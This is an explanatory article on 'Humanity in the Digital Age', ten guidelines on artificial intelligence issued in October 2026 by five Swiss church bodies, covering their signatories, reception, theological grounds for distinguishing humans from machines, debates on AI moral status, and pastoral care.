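# The Swiss churches' ten guidelines on artificial intelligence

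## Who issued the guidelines and what they say

"Humanity in the Digital Age" (in German, "Menschlichkeit im digitalen Zeitalter") is a set of ten guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) that five Swiss church bodies published on 12 October 2026. The five are the Protestant Church in Switzerland (EKS, after its German name), the Swiss Bishops' Conference, the Christian Catholic Church of Switzerland, the association Freikirchen.ch and the Swiss Evangelical Alliance (SEA). Each guideline consists of a one-sentence principle followed by an explanation. The principles cover topics such as the difference between people and machines, data, energy use and political power. The five bodies wrote the guidelines mainly for leaders of churches, congregations and church organisations, but also offer them as a contribution to public debate.

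A parish is most likely to encounter generative AI, which is software trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images or sound on request. A chatbot, a program that converses in text or speech, now usually runs on a large language model, which has learned from enormous quantities of writing how words and sentences tend to continue and composes its answers on that basis. The answers read smoothly whether or not they are correct. *Predigen mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ellert, 2026) reports that a growing number of pastors in Germany prepare sermons with such programs, and that "sermon generators" offer a finished text within seconds. In one example, a pastor on the island of Heligoland received a sermon on the betrayal of Jesus in Luke's Gospel in which Jesus kissed Judas, although in the Bible Judas comes to kiss Jesus.

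Réformés.ch's *Le personnel ecclésial mitigé sur l'intérêt de l'IA* (2026) presents the first survey on AI among Reformed pastors and deacons in French-speaking Switzerland. About half of the respondents habitually use AI for biblical research, while 90% never use it for spiritual accompaniment. The survey found little consensus on most other points. The guidelines therefore reached a profession that had already begun to use AI but had largely kept it out of spiritual accompaniment.

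### Publication and the Zurich conference

The signatories released the guidelines to the media on Monday 12 October and put the full text on a dedicated website. Swissinfo's *Swiss churches adopt ten guidelines on use of AI* (2026) appeared the same day. So did the fullest of the early reports, *Schweizer Kirchen legen "Zehn Gebote" zum Umgang mit KI vor*, in which the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress printed all ten principles. The international Christian press followed later that week. One of its reports, Kenny's *Swiss churches and Christian organisations adopt 10 guidelines* (2026), discusses the Swiss text alongside *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), which was published in May 2026 and called for international guidelines on AI. Kenny does not claim that the encyclical prompted the Swiss initiative, and it would be odd to advance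 a papal programme through a text that four bodies outside the Roman Catholic Church had to agree on.

Réformés.ch's *Déclaration œcuménique sur l'usage de l'IA* (2026) announced on 16 October that the guidelines would be publicly presented in Zurich on 20 October, eight days after their publication. Its summary did not name a venue. The EKS had scheduled a one-day conference at the Paulus Akademie in Zurich for the same date, and Evangelisch-reformierte Kirche Schweiz's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) is the conference programme. The title is a phrase the philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined to mock the idea that the mind is a separate thing inside the body. The EKS's centre for theology and ethics ran the event for church leaders, pastors, staff and interested members of different churches. Its partners included the SEA and Vox Ethica, a Catholic body for ethical questions.

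The day was scheduled to run from 9.30 to 17.00. Thilo Stadelmann, an AI researcher at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, was to open with a lecture on what AI is and is not. Sarah Spiekermann, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was to follow with "10 rules for the digital world". Participants could then choose two of seven workshops. One was about the image of God, the biblical teaching that human beings are created in a special relation to God, in the machine age. Others covered AI in pastoral care and preaching, in the spiritual care of hospital patients, and judgement in times of fake news. Simeon Stiefel of the SEA offered a workshop on a "traffic-light system" for church use of AI. The day was to end with a podcast recording. The organisers wanted a sober discussion that avoided both alarmism and naivety.

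The programme does not mention the guidelines. The conference was probably the setting for their presentation, judging by its date, city and organiser, but whether the presentation went ahead there is unconfirmed. The press reports cannot confirm it because they were written beforehand. Even the article by Métreau (2026), in *Églises suisses et IA*, is dated 21 October but marked as last revised on 13 October.

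### The five signatories

The Protestant Church in Switzerland (EKS) is the national body of the Reformed cantonal churches, which trace their origins to the sixteenth-century Reformation of Zwingli in Zurich and Calvin in Geneva. Swiss federal law leaves relations between church and state to the cantons, so the cantonal churches have their own constitutions, synods (elected church parliaments) and budgets. The EKS represents them and can make recommendations, but a parish answers to its cantonal church.

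The Swiss Bishops' Conference consists of the Roman Catholic bishops and the two territorial abbots, who head abbeys with a small territory outside any diocese. In a charter dated 2 June 2026, its members describe their task as coordinating work that goes beyond a single diocese and representing the Roman Catholic Church to the state, society and the media (Conférence des évêques suisses, 2026). Each bishop still governs his own diocese. In most cantons, separate church corporations under public law hold parish money, and the charter describes collaboration with them, not authority over them.

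The Christian Catholic Church is the Swiss Old Catholic church. It arose in the 1870s among Catholics who rejected the new dogma of papal infallibility, and it remains separate from Rome. A bishop and a synod of clergy and lay people lead it together, so national decisions have a shorter path to the parishes than in the EKS. It also has a strong academic tradition for such a small church. The Schweizerische Theologische Gesellschaft's *SThG Bulletin* (2025) recounts that the canton of Bern founded a faculty for its theology in 1874 and that the subject had its own faculty until 2001.

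Freikirchen.ch is the umbrella association of the free churches, which are Protestant, mostly evangelical, and independent of the cantonal Reformed churches. They rely largely on donations and value their self-government. The association can speak for its members but has little power to direct a local congregation.

The Swiss Evangelical Alliance is a network rather than a church. It links evangelical Christians in Reformed and free churches with one another and with Christian organisations, so its constituency overlaps with that of Freikirchen.ch. It works by persuasion. The Alliance had addressed AI before the joint text appeared. Its leaflet for churches accepts using AI to save time on sermon preparation, provided the preacher's own competence and spiritual engagement with the text do not suffer (Schweizerische Evangelische Allianz, 2026).

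Christian Daily International's *Swiss churches across five traditions issue joint ethical guidelines on artificial intelligence* (2026) refers to five traditions in its headline, but its opening sentence lists four: Protestant, Roman Catholic, Old Catholic and evangelical. Four is the better count because the last two signatories overlap. The group is still unusually broad, since it includes churches with public-law status, congregations that have deliberately kept their distance from the state, and both the Roman Catholic Church and the Old Catholic Church, which broke with Rome.

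### How much of Switzerland they represent

The signatories are addressing a country where people with no religious affiliation are the largest group. This group overtook Catholics in 2022, when it reached 34%, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *The population with no religious affiliation is now the largest group* (2024). Its share had grown by more than 13 percentage points since 2010 and stood at 42% among people aged 25 to 34. The Reformed decline began earlier and was larger. Forster (2025), in *Switzerland*, puts the Reformed share at 49% in 1970, 34% in 2000 and 19.5% in 2023. Le News' *Decline in faith and religious practice continues in Switzerland* (2025) reports from official data that most people who leave cite a lack or loss of faith, and that former Catholics in particular also cite disagreement with their church's positions.

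The most recent official data are for 2024, and Evangelical Focus' *In Switzerland, almost 4 in 10 are now 'religious nones'* covers part of them. The table adds the latest available figures from earlier years for the two large churches.

| Group | Share of population | Year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No religious affiliation | almost 40% | 2024 | Evangelical Focus |
| Roman Catholic | 32% | 2022 | Federal Statistical Office |
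| Reformed | 19.5% | 2023 | Forster |
| Other Christian communities | 6% | 2024 | Evangelical Focus |
| Muslim | 6% | 2024 | Evangelical Focus |
| Other religious communities | 1.3% | 2024 | Evangelical Focus |
| Jewish | 0.2% | 2024 | Evangelical Focus |

The column adds up to more than 100% because the years differ and both large churches have been shrinking. Based on the 2024 figures alone, all Christian communities together make up roughly half the population. The 6% for "other Christian communities" covers Baptists, Brethren, charismatics and other independent groups, and is not a membership figure for Freikirchen.ch or the SEA.

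The five include no Orthodox church and no Jewish, Muslim or other non-Christian community. The absence of other religions is unsurprising, since the text argues from Christian belief. The absence of the Orthodox churches matters more, because the tenth principle is written in the name of "the Swiss churches" without qualification.

### The ten principles

In English the ten headline sentences run as follows:

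1. Human beings are something other than machines.
2. Relationships live from bodily experience.
3. Personal formation cannot be delegated.
4. It is not technology that writes history.
5. Truth needs checking and transparency.
6. Having a say must stay protected.
7. People are more than their data.
8. Ecological responsibility also applies to the digital.
9. Digital power needs limits and participation.
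10. We, the Swiss churches, shape the AI revolution together.

According to Kathpress's summary of the website, the guidelines rest on the conviction that God has created all human beings and addresses them, and that their dignity is *unverfügbar*, meaning that it is not at anyone's disposal. Human dignity here is the worth that every person has regardless of ability or usefulness. The signatories conclude that technology must serve the well-being of people and of the world they share with other creatures. It should enable people to take part, and it may neither control them nor treat them as incapable of deciding for themselves.

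Some of the German words mean more than their English equivalents. The adjective *leiblich*, in the second principle, comes from *Leib*, the body as a person lives in it, whereas *Körper* can also mean a physical object. *Persönlichkeitsbildung*, in the third, is broader than schooling and covers the growth of character, judgement and faith. The sixth and ninth principles use two terms that an English reader could easily confuse. *Mitbestimmung* (having a say) concerns people's part in decisions that affect them, and is also the usual German word for employees' rights in company decisions. *Teilhabe* (participation) concerns people's share in the benefits of digital technology and in shaping it.

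The headline sentences also differ in kind. "People are more than their data" is a statement about what people are, and readers have to work out what it implies for, say, a membership database. "Having a say must stay protected" is a demand, but it does not specify who must meet it. Only in the last one do the churches promise something themselves, and the German present tense (*gestalten*, "shape") could mean either that they already do it or that they intend to. The headlines alone give a parish council little to act on, but some of the explanations contain specific rules, such as a ban on entering confidential pastoral information into any AI system.

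### Why "ten commandments"

The signatories call their text *Leitlinien*, or guidelines, and the biblical label came from the press. Kathpress put "Zehn Gebote" in its headline, in quotation marks, and called the text the "ten commandments", so to speak, of the Swiss churches on AI. Swissinfo wrote of ten "commandments" or guidelines, and Kenny repeated the phrase without the quotation marks. The number ten and the religious authorship are enough to explain the nickname, but it fits the content badly. The biblical commandments are orders, which the book of Exodus presents as the words of God. None of the ten Swiss sentences is grammatically an order, and the signatories present them as their own position in a debate.

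Universität Innsbruck's *10 Regeln für die digitale Welt*, the subject of Spiekermann's lecture at the Zurich conference, is a closer match for the form of the commandments. Nearly all its rules are imperatives: do not ascribe humanity to machines, do not destroy nature for the sake of technical progress, do not treat people as mere data objects. These three clearly overlap in subject with the first, eighth and seventh Swiss principles, respectively. It is unclear whether the Swiss drafters worked from these rules. Concerns about humanity, nature and data recur in many texts on digital ethics, and neither Kathpress nor Kenny mentions a borrowing.

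### Whom the text addresses and whether it binds anyone

According to Kathpress, the guidelines address church institutions, congregations and *Werke*, a term for church agencies such as aid and mission organisations. Christian Daily International writes that the text is chiefly for leaders. That would mean parish councils, clergy, heads of church offices and managers of church charities, more than individual churchgoers. The guidelines are also meant to contribute to the wider debate, in which the churches can only try to persuade legislators and technology companies.

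The guidelines have only slightly more legal force inside the churches. Christian Daily International reports that all five bodies adopted the text, which makes it their official position but not church law. The website offers "orientation", and neither Kathpress nor Kenny mentions a sanction, a supervisory body or a deadline. In the charter of the Conférence des évêques suisses, the Catholic bishops distinguish norms and directives, which they issue together where canon law (the law of the Catholic Church) provides for it, from orientations and statements on theological, social and ethical questions. The AI text belongs with the orientations, judging by its title and subject.

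The remaining four signatories have no stronger instrument in this case, or have not used one. A rule about AI becomes binding on a pastor or a parish secretary when it is adopted by a body with authority over them, which can be a cantonal church, a bishop for his diocese, the leadership of a free church, or an employer through staff regulations. Existing duties, such as professional secrecy, apply with or without the guidelines. The word "prohibition" in press reports about pastoral information describes how firmly the signatories worded the rule, but not who would enforce it.

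Little is public about the drafting. Réformés.ch writes that the churches developed the guidelines jointly, and Kenny also credits all five bodies. Kathpress and Kenny name no individual authors and do not say which points were contested. The partners had working relationships to build on, which makes a joint text easier to explain. In its annual report for 2025, the Conférence des évêques suisses (2026) records the launch of Vox Ethica in June of that year, together with the association of the Catholic cantonal corporations and the aid agency Action de Carême. In September it opened a centre for spiritual care in the health system with the EKS and the same association. Theologians from the EKS and the SEA also work together on AI in the Zurich programme.

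### What the signatories said at publication

Rita Famos, the president of the EKS, justified the initiative in a statement quoted by Kathpress, saying that AI is changing how people learn, work and deal with one another. She was pleased that the churches in Switzerland speak with one voice on it. Her satisfaction is understandable given the differences among the signatories. Pope Leo XIV has spoken out clearly against using AI for sermons. The Reformed churches hold to the priesthood of all believers, the teaching that no clerical class stands between the faithful and God, and they have no office that could settle such a question for every pastor. None of the ten headline sentences mentions sermons, and the churches perhaps found it easier to agree on principles than they would have on that practice.

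Charles Morerod, who became president of the Bishops' Conference in 2025, said that anyone who talks about artificial intelligence is always talking about human beings as well. He described the guidelines as connecting the theological question of what makes us who we are with the practical question of how to handle these tools. His remark explains why a document on software begins with a sentence about human nature, and it makes the practical advice depend, at least in part, on whether that sentence can be defended. Frank Bangerter, the bishop of the Christian Catholic Church, stressed the people whom technical progress leaves behind.

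## Why the guidelines set human beings apart from machines

The signatories put a claim about what people are, "Human beings are something other than machines", as the first guideline, ahead of all their practical advice. It depends on the conviction behind the whole text, that God has created all human beings and addresses them, and that their dignity is at no one's disposal. The signatories conclude from this, in Christian Daily International's summary, that human dignity rather than technical capability should determine how churches and society use AI. A parish that can automate a task therefore still has to consider whether doing so respects human dignity.

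### The argument in four steps

One can set out the reasoning as follows:

1. God creates every human being and addresses each one.
2. Human dignity rests on this relation to God and not on performance, so nobody can earn it, lose it or take it from someone else.
3. People make machines, and machines do not stand in this relation to God.
4. People must therefore judge technology by whether it serves human beings and the world they share with other creatures.

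Kathpress reports the first and last steps of this argument almost in the signatories' own words. The two steps in between are an interpretation of the text. They offer a reason why dignity should be *unverfügbar* and why a document on ethics opens by contrasting people with machines.

The word "addresses" adds to "creates" the idea that the person God speaks to is a "you", who can answer or refuse to answer. "Creates" alone would not set people apart from animals, plants and stones, which in Christian belief God also created. God starts the conversation, so a person does not have to do anything to qualify for it.

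Protestants and Catholics both commonly separate a person's dignity from their performance. Tobias Jarzombek-Guth, who leads a project on AI skills for teachers at Protestant schools, told Katrin von Bechtolsheim in *Was ist evangelisch an KI?* (2026) that a person's worth does not depend on achievement, because God wants and accepts people with their weaknesses and mistakes. In Kathpress' *Experten* (August 2026), the Salzburg priest Johannes Lackner and Brother Thomas, a member of a religious order, also warned against reducing people to their efficiency. On this view, if a program writes a parish council's minutes faster and better than the volunteer who has done it for twenty years, the council may use the program, but the volunteer is worth no less than before, and the council should treat her accordingly.

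Human dignity alone does not fully justify the conclusion about technology. Dignity directly supports the prohibitions, since anyone who uses technology to control people, or to treat them as incapable of deciding for themselves, disregards their worth. It gives less support to the demand that technology promote well-being, because a trivial computer game can do little for well-being without violating anyone's dignity. To justify that demand, the signatories need a further premise, such as that God gave people their technical skill for the good of others.

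The statement about machines matters less to the argument than its place at the top of the list suggests. Human beings would keep their dignity even if some machine did stand in a relation to God. That relation would matter only if human and machine interests conflicted, when the machine's own good might count for something. The signatories are instead worried about overvaluing machines, and Kenny reports their warning that, without clear moral boundaries, society risks placing machines above the people they should serve.

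The German Catholic bishops had made a similar demand on 30 September. Their chairman, Heiner Wilmer, said according to Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe* that AI must always serve people and that people must never have to adapt to AI. Taken literally, this is too strict, because people adapt to almost every tool they use, including the church organ and the railway timetable. The Swiss test is easier to defend because it allows adaptation that does people good.

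### The image of God as an ability

Theologians usually explain the special relation between God and human beings with the first chapter of Genesis, in which God creates humankind in his own image. The Bible does not define this image, and interpreters have understood it in three main ways: as an ability, above all reason; as a relation to God; or as a task God has given to humankind. The choice matters for the first guideline because recent AI challenges the interpretation based on ability but hardly affects the other two.

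Western theology has long tended to locate the image of God in human reason. Augustine located it in the reason by which human beings surpass the animals, and Thomas Aquinas regarded knowing as the activity proper to human beings. Both appear in *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that the Vatican offices for doctrine and for culture and education issued on 28 January 2025. The note describes intelligence as an essential aspect of humankind's creation in the image of God. Following Aquinas, it distinguishes two sides of this intelligence. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, which comes before the reasoning and gives it a foundation.

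Machines can now exercise *ratio* on a very large scale. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Human mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had written out every step in a form that a computer could verify. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents did this in 11 days under the direction of one researcher.

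The other result looks more like a discovery. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions. Most computer scientists had assumed that the time needed for the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of it. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its internal models found the core of the new method without human input.

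These results show that success at very demanding reasoning no longer distinguishes human beings, though they do not prove that a machine understands mathematics as a person does, let alone that it has experiences. If reasoning at this level is enough to bear the image of God, some machines would seem to bear it as well. Anyone who equates the image with reason must either accept this or conclude that the image consists at least partly in something else.

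The Vatican offices anticipated the difficulty and replied that "intelligence" means different things for humans and AI. They write that human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, while AI's is functional, which means that people judge a system by whether its responses are suitable, regardless of how it produces them. Their example is the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine passes as intelligent if a human being cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. The test covers particular intellectual tasks but leaves out emotions, creativity and the aesthetic, moral and religious senses. The Vatican offices conclude that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

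Part of this reply has become less convincing. One of the note's footnotes contrasts machine computation with human thought, which it describes as creative and able to go beyond its starting data. The 3-SAT method was not in any textbook, since most experts believed that no such method existed. One can deny that finding it was creative only if creativity means something other than producing a new and valuable idea.

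Another footnote offers a more robust defence, which says that even if a future general AI proved to be truly intelligent, its intelligence would remain functional. No mathematical result can overturn this claim, because it is not about results. But making it means no longer trying to identify what is distinctive about humans by what they can do. The note understands reason very broadly, to include knowing, willing, loving, choosing and desiring, and the bodily abilities connected with them. In the passage it cites from an earlier Vatican declaration, dignity rests on the person as an inseparable unity of body and soul. Advances in AI therefore threaten the note's position less than they would threaten a view that simply equated the image of God with reasoning power.

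Defenders of the ability reading can also base their case on consciousness instead of reason. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel holds that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are (Christian Daily International, *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, 2026). He may be right, but an AI's behaviour will not show whether he is. In Kathpress' *Ethiker Kirchschläger* (November 2026), the ethicist Peter Kirchschläger points out that a robot can simulate emotions so well that he would no longer notice it was a machine. This is a warning against mistaking simulated feeling for real feeling, but it also means that outward signs would be of little help in recognising real feeling if a machine ever had it.

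Predictions about what machines cannot do also tend to become outdated quickly. In Ferment's *Wie eine wiederkäuende Kuh* ("Like a cow chewing the cud", 2024), a Swiss magazine interview, the interviewee expected AI to become ever more stupid, because programs such as ChatGPT increasingly learn from text that such programs have produced. Two years later AI models were finding new mathematics. A parish that had based its case for human dignity on this prediction would have needed a new argument.

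In Herder Korrespondenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Transhumanismus*, Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic bishop of Essen, concludes from this that the debate on AI needs a change of perspective. He denies that the decisive question is which last ability people can still claim as theirs alone. Apart from the record of failed predictions, there is a good reason to agree with him. If human worth rests on a list of such abilities, any new product can threaten it, and each loss from the list looks like a loss of dignity. The approach also had trouble long before computers. Newborn children and people with advanced dementia cannot prove theorems, and some cannot hold a conversation, yet Christians do not regard them as lesser images of God.

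The older contrast with animals helps to explain why the ability reading seemed so natural, since reasoning distinguishes a human being from a horse. When the comparison is with a program that reasons well, the more obvious differences are traits people share with horses, such as having a living body and being mortal. The signatories discuss the body in their second guideline.

### The image as a relation and as a task

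On the relational reading, human beings are the image of God because God turns to them and they can live in response. Karl Barth, the best-known Swiss Reformed theologian of the twentieth century, understood the image as an encounter between an "I" and a "you". The signatories' phrase about people whom God "addresses" fits this reading best, although their short statement of the conviction does not mention the image of God.

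Thomas Schärtl (2025) argues along similar lines from a Catholic position. In *Anthropologie à Dieu?*, he writes that the traditional view, which puts human beings at the centre of the world, no longer seems an adequate answer to AI and to visions of technically enhanced humans. He proposes an understanding of human beings based on relation, inspired by the Council of Nicaea, which affirmed the full divinity of Christ in 325. He sees the human being as the creature that encounters God. This disposition brings a special kind of empathy and an ability to meet another as "you". Schärtl does not claim that only human beings can have this disposition.

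AI results do not undermine the relational reading, because God does not decide whom to address based on performance. A machine's or a person's claim on God's attention stays the same even if the machine solves a problem in complexity theory and the person fails at long division. However, nobody can verify the relation from outside. Believers accept it in faith, and people without that faith will want another basis for dignity.

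This reading holds only if God initiates the relation. If the relation depended on a person's empathy or ability to reply, the distinction between humans and machines would again rest on abilities, and chatbots already imitate both of these. In a similar but secular argument, the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh have argued that the moral standing of robots depends largely on how people relate to them, and less on hidden inner properties. A user's attachment to a chatbot could then contribute to the chatbot's moral standing. Christians who ground dignity in God's address need not accept this, since human attachment does not create a relation with God.

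Reading the image of God as a task draws on the next lines of the same chapter of Genesis, where God charges humankind with ruling over other living things, and on the second chapter, where Adam is to cultivate and keep the garden. In the ancient Near East, a king could count as the image of a god because he ruled on the god's behalf, and Genesis arguably extends this role to everyone. The working paper by Wolf, Krebs and colleagues (2025), in *Gemeinde & Digitalisierung*, which the SEA supported, applies the idea to AI, treating the ability to create it as a reflection of the role God gave people, which includes responsible influence on culture. The paper also compares programming languages with Adam's naming of the animals, describing them as a weaker form of the same capacity to order the world.

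Pope Francis had made a related point to the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, in June 2024. The Vatican's German text of his speech, *Ein faszinierendes und unheimliches Instrument* (2024), describes AI as a product of the creative potential that God has given to human beings. On this view, a powerful AI system is evidence of human talent and does not threaten human standing. The idea also fills a gap in the argument from dignity. If God gave people their skill in order to care for the world, they have a reason to build technology that does good, not just to avoid harm.

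Yet more capable AI makes the human task harder to carry out, though it does not transfer the task to the machine. Wolf and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that AI would remain dependent on human input and supervision, and that the greater risk was misuse by people, whom they regard as fallen and prone to abuse power. A model that finds an algorithm without human input weakens the first claim. The task reading can still hold if one distinguishes doing work from being responsible for it. A parish that hires a roofer, for example, remains responsible for its church. Jarzombek-Guth says that a teacher who leaves part of the grading to a model also gives up responsibility for it, and that nobody receives this responsibility because the system cannot answer for its recommendation.

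The task is a weaker basis for dignity than the relation, because a newborn child does not cultivate or keep anything. Even if God gave the task to humankind as a whole, that explains the responsibility of the species better than the worth of each member. The two readings work best together, with the relation as the basis for dignity and the task as the basis for judging technology. The signatories' conviction that God addresses human beings and their concern for the shared world suggest this combination, though they do not present it as a theory of the image of God.

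Because of this way of arguing, no new model will refute the first guideline, but the guideline is also too general to help anyone choose between two models. In *Theologische Positionen zu Transhumanismus und KI*, a survey of German-language theology on AI and transhumanism, van Oorschot finds that theologians' picture of the technology comes more from their understanding of human beings than from current systems. She calls this a "mirror imaginary". The first guideline fits her description, because the signatories could have published it in the same words in 1990.

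### Human limits in *Magnifica humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV discusses the difference between people and machines in the third chapter of his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026). Its heading refers to the greatness of the human person in the face of the promises of AI. The Pope calls AI a valuable aid that requires caution, then discusses what people must not lose. He then addresses transhumanism and posthumanism, which he treats as narratives underlying the technology.

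According to the note *Antiqua et nova*, transhumanists expect technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, while posthumanists expect it to change human identity so much that the result will no longer count as truly human. The Vatican offices say that both groups see the body chiefly as an obstacle, and that this view contradicts a proper understanding of dignity.

Leo responds to these hopes by placing the limits, the heart and the greatness of human beings under a single heading. In the words of the next heading, what is truly "more than human" is grace, God's unearned gift in Christian teaching. If limits belong to human greatness, a system with fewer limits is not a better version of a person. Jarzombek-Guth makes the same point from the Protestant side. In the stories around the makers of generative AI, he finds a habit of treating mortality and vulnerability as faults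 to repair, whereas the Christian view does not regard being finite as a defect.

A critic may fairly object that many limits are simply bad, and that churches have run hospitals for centuries to reduce them. The Pope's chapter is easier to accept if it is read as rejecting the idea that people with more limits are worth less, rather than as praising limits for their own sake.

The encyclical has teaching authority for Roman Catholics but not for the other four signatories. Still, its overlap with the Protestant interview helps explain how a Catholic bishops' conference and an evangelical alliance could endorse the same sentence about people and machines.

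### Whether the argument needs God

Many Swiss residents without a religious affiliation will reject the claim that God creates and addresses everyone, and with it the signatories' grounds for human dignity. They may still accept dignity on other grounds. Article 7 of the Federal Constitution already commits the state to respecting and protecting human dignity. The constitution's preamble invokes God, but Article 7 gives no religious reason and protects believers and non-believers alike.

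The federal government applies the same legal order to AI. The Swiss Federal Council's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence for the Confederation* (2021), written for the federal administration, names the Federal Constitution in particular as a legal basis for the use of AI. The first principle on the government's list, as recorded in the OECD's *Guidelines on AI* (2025), is "Putting people at the heart of the matter". A citizen can therefore reach a standard close to the churches' own without relying on their theology.

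There are also philosophical grounds for setting human beings apart from machines. Werthner et al. (2019), in *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus*, called for Enlightenment and humanism in the design of digital technology. They acknowledged that machines surpass people at many tasks in speed, precision and even analytic deduction, but did not regard this as a reason to value people less. *Die ethischen Herausforderungen der Digitalisierung* (2025), an essay on digital ethics in the German cultural policy journal Kulturpolitische Mitteilungen, derives its standards from the liberal and humanist ethics of the Enlightenment, which liberal societies have written into law as basic and human rights.

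Secular accounts of dignity have difficulties too. The Enlightenment philosopher Immanuel Kant based dignity on the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral laws. Because this is also an ability, it raises some of the same questions about infants and advanced AI as equating God's image with reason. Kantians can reply that solving problems is different from binding oneself to a moral law, which is a stronger argument than appealing to intelligence alone. Others base human rights on membership of the human family. This covers everyone from birth but raises the question of why species should matter morally.

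Secular thinkers also disagree about humanism itself, so their starting points are open to dispute, as those of believers are. In Vogt and Frankenreiter's *Mensch werden*, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin argues for a normative humanist understanding of human beings, Stefan Lorenz Sorgner argues for a "metahumanism" between transhumanism and critical posthumanism, and Markus Vogt responds by criticising both post- and transhumanism.

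The churches can take part in public debate without settling the dispute over foundations. People can agree for different reasons that nobody may treat a patient or an employee as a mere object. According to *Umgang mit KI-Technologien*, a German paper on ethical principles for AI, Christian ethicists today largely see their field as grounded in human rights, which makes such agreement easier. The theological premise explains why the churches hold this position, but the case for others to share it rests on the constitution and human rights.

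### Could an AI system matter for its own sake?

The harder objection is that AI systems might come to have moral status, as some philosophers and AI researchers think. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that people can wrong it and not just damage it. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for these traits. They do not claim that existing systems are conscious.

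Their case depends partly on the theory that consciousness comes from the way a system processes information. If that is right, the material may not matter, and a computer could in principle have experiences. The Vatican offices reject this kind of theory because it reduces the mind to its functions. Jarzombek-Guth states without qualification that the technology has no consciousness. The mathematical results do not settle the question, since a system might find proofs without feeling anything. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are also poor evidence, because it has learned from human writing how people talk about theirs.

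The wording of the first guideline leaves open whether machines can have moral status. The German phrase *etwas anderes als* ("something other than") expresses a difference between humans and machines but does not imply that only humans count morally. Human beings are also something other than dogs, and most people still think it possible to wrong a dog. Universität Innsbruck's rule against ascribing humanity to machines comes closer to ruling out moral status for machines, but it would still permit ascribing to them a moral status unlike the human one.

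The reconstructed argument goes further than the first guideline because it includes the claim that machines do not stand in the relation to God on which human dignity rests. Even so, it would exclude machines only from human dignity, not from every kind of moral consideration. The signatories' test for technology also covers other creatures, and Article 120 of the Swiss Federal Constitution, on gene technology outside the human field, requires legislators to take account of the "dignity of living beings". The article does not protect computer programs, which are not living beings, but it shows that one can take human dignity seriously without denying that anything else has worth.

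A signatory could reasonably say that the first guideline is meant to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, and that speculation about future machines can wait. That is sensible practical advice for parishes, but it would be less satisfactory as a final position, because the claim that machines lack any relation to God rests on theological judgement alone. The judgement is not unanimous, since Schärtl refuses to treat the encounter with God as exclusively human, although this does not mean he thinks machines are capable of it.

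Legal personhood does not require feelings or dignity. Companies have it, which lets them own property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026).

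His argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious. If an AI system were liable for the harm it caused, its manufacturer or operator could blame the system and avoid liability. The system would feel no punishment and might have no assets to pay compensation. Someone who believes AI can be conscious could accept this argument and oppose legal personhood for the systems now on the market.

The Pope's warning is less convincing as an argument against any legal protection for AI systems. Under the Swiss Civil Code, animals are neither things nor legal persons, and their owners remain responsible for them. If good evidence of suffering in AI systems ever emerged, legislators could similarly forbid cruelty to them without making them legal persons, and the manufacturers would remain liable.

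## Relationships, pastoral care and personal formation

The first guideline gives a parish a conviction about people and machines but little practical guidance. The second and third, "Relationships live from bodily experience" and "Personal formation cannot be delegated", are closer to the daily work of a church, which is largely visiting, listening, preaching and teaching. Métreau introduces the guidelines as being about what the signatories believe no avatar will be able to replace.

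### What a body adds to a relationship

Bodily experience, in the sense of the German *leiblich*, includes being present with another person, touching them and sharing their vulnerability. A pastor who visits a dying man in hospital may notice, before he tells her, that he has stopped eating. She can hold his hand or sit beside him without talking. She gives up her afternoon to be with him, and she shares his vulnerability, because the visit may upset her and she too will die one day. The introduction to *Was ist evangelisch an KI?* contrasts this with AI, which it says can do almost anything but risks nothing.

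Critics of AI in pastoral care, the personal support that church workers give in illness, grief or guilt, often claim both that a chatbot cannot do what a present person does and that people come to harm when a chatbot stands in for a person. The leaflet of the Schweizerische Evangelische Allianz makes the first claim, telling church members that AI cannot replace human interaction, pastoral care, prayer and authentic preaching. The Lucerne ethicist Peter Kirchschläger said much the same in an interview summarised in the University of Lucerne's *Artificial intelligence cannot provide pastoral care* (2024).

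Whether a chatbot can do what a human visitor does and whether it harms people are separate questions. A prayer book cannot do what a visitor does, yet nobody thinks it harms the reader. A chatbot might comfort an old woman as well as most visitors would and still harm her, if her family stopped coming because she seemed content. The wording of the second guideline supports only the claim that a chatbot cannot do what a visitor does, and the claim that it harms people needs evidence about its effects.

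### Telephone calls, housebound people and secrets

Churches have long offered pastoral care without physical presence. Volunteers at Die Dargebotene Hand ("the outstretched hand"), a Swiss telephone helpline founded in 1957, listen to callers they never see. The guideline's phrase "live from" suggests that relationships draw on bodily experience even when people are apart. This is a weaker claim than that help requires two people to be in the same room, to which the helpline would be a counterexample. Two people can stay friends by letter for a year because they have spent time together before. A helpline volunteer has never met the caller, but she knows from her own life what a sleepless night is like.

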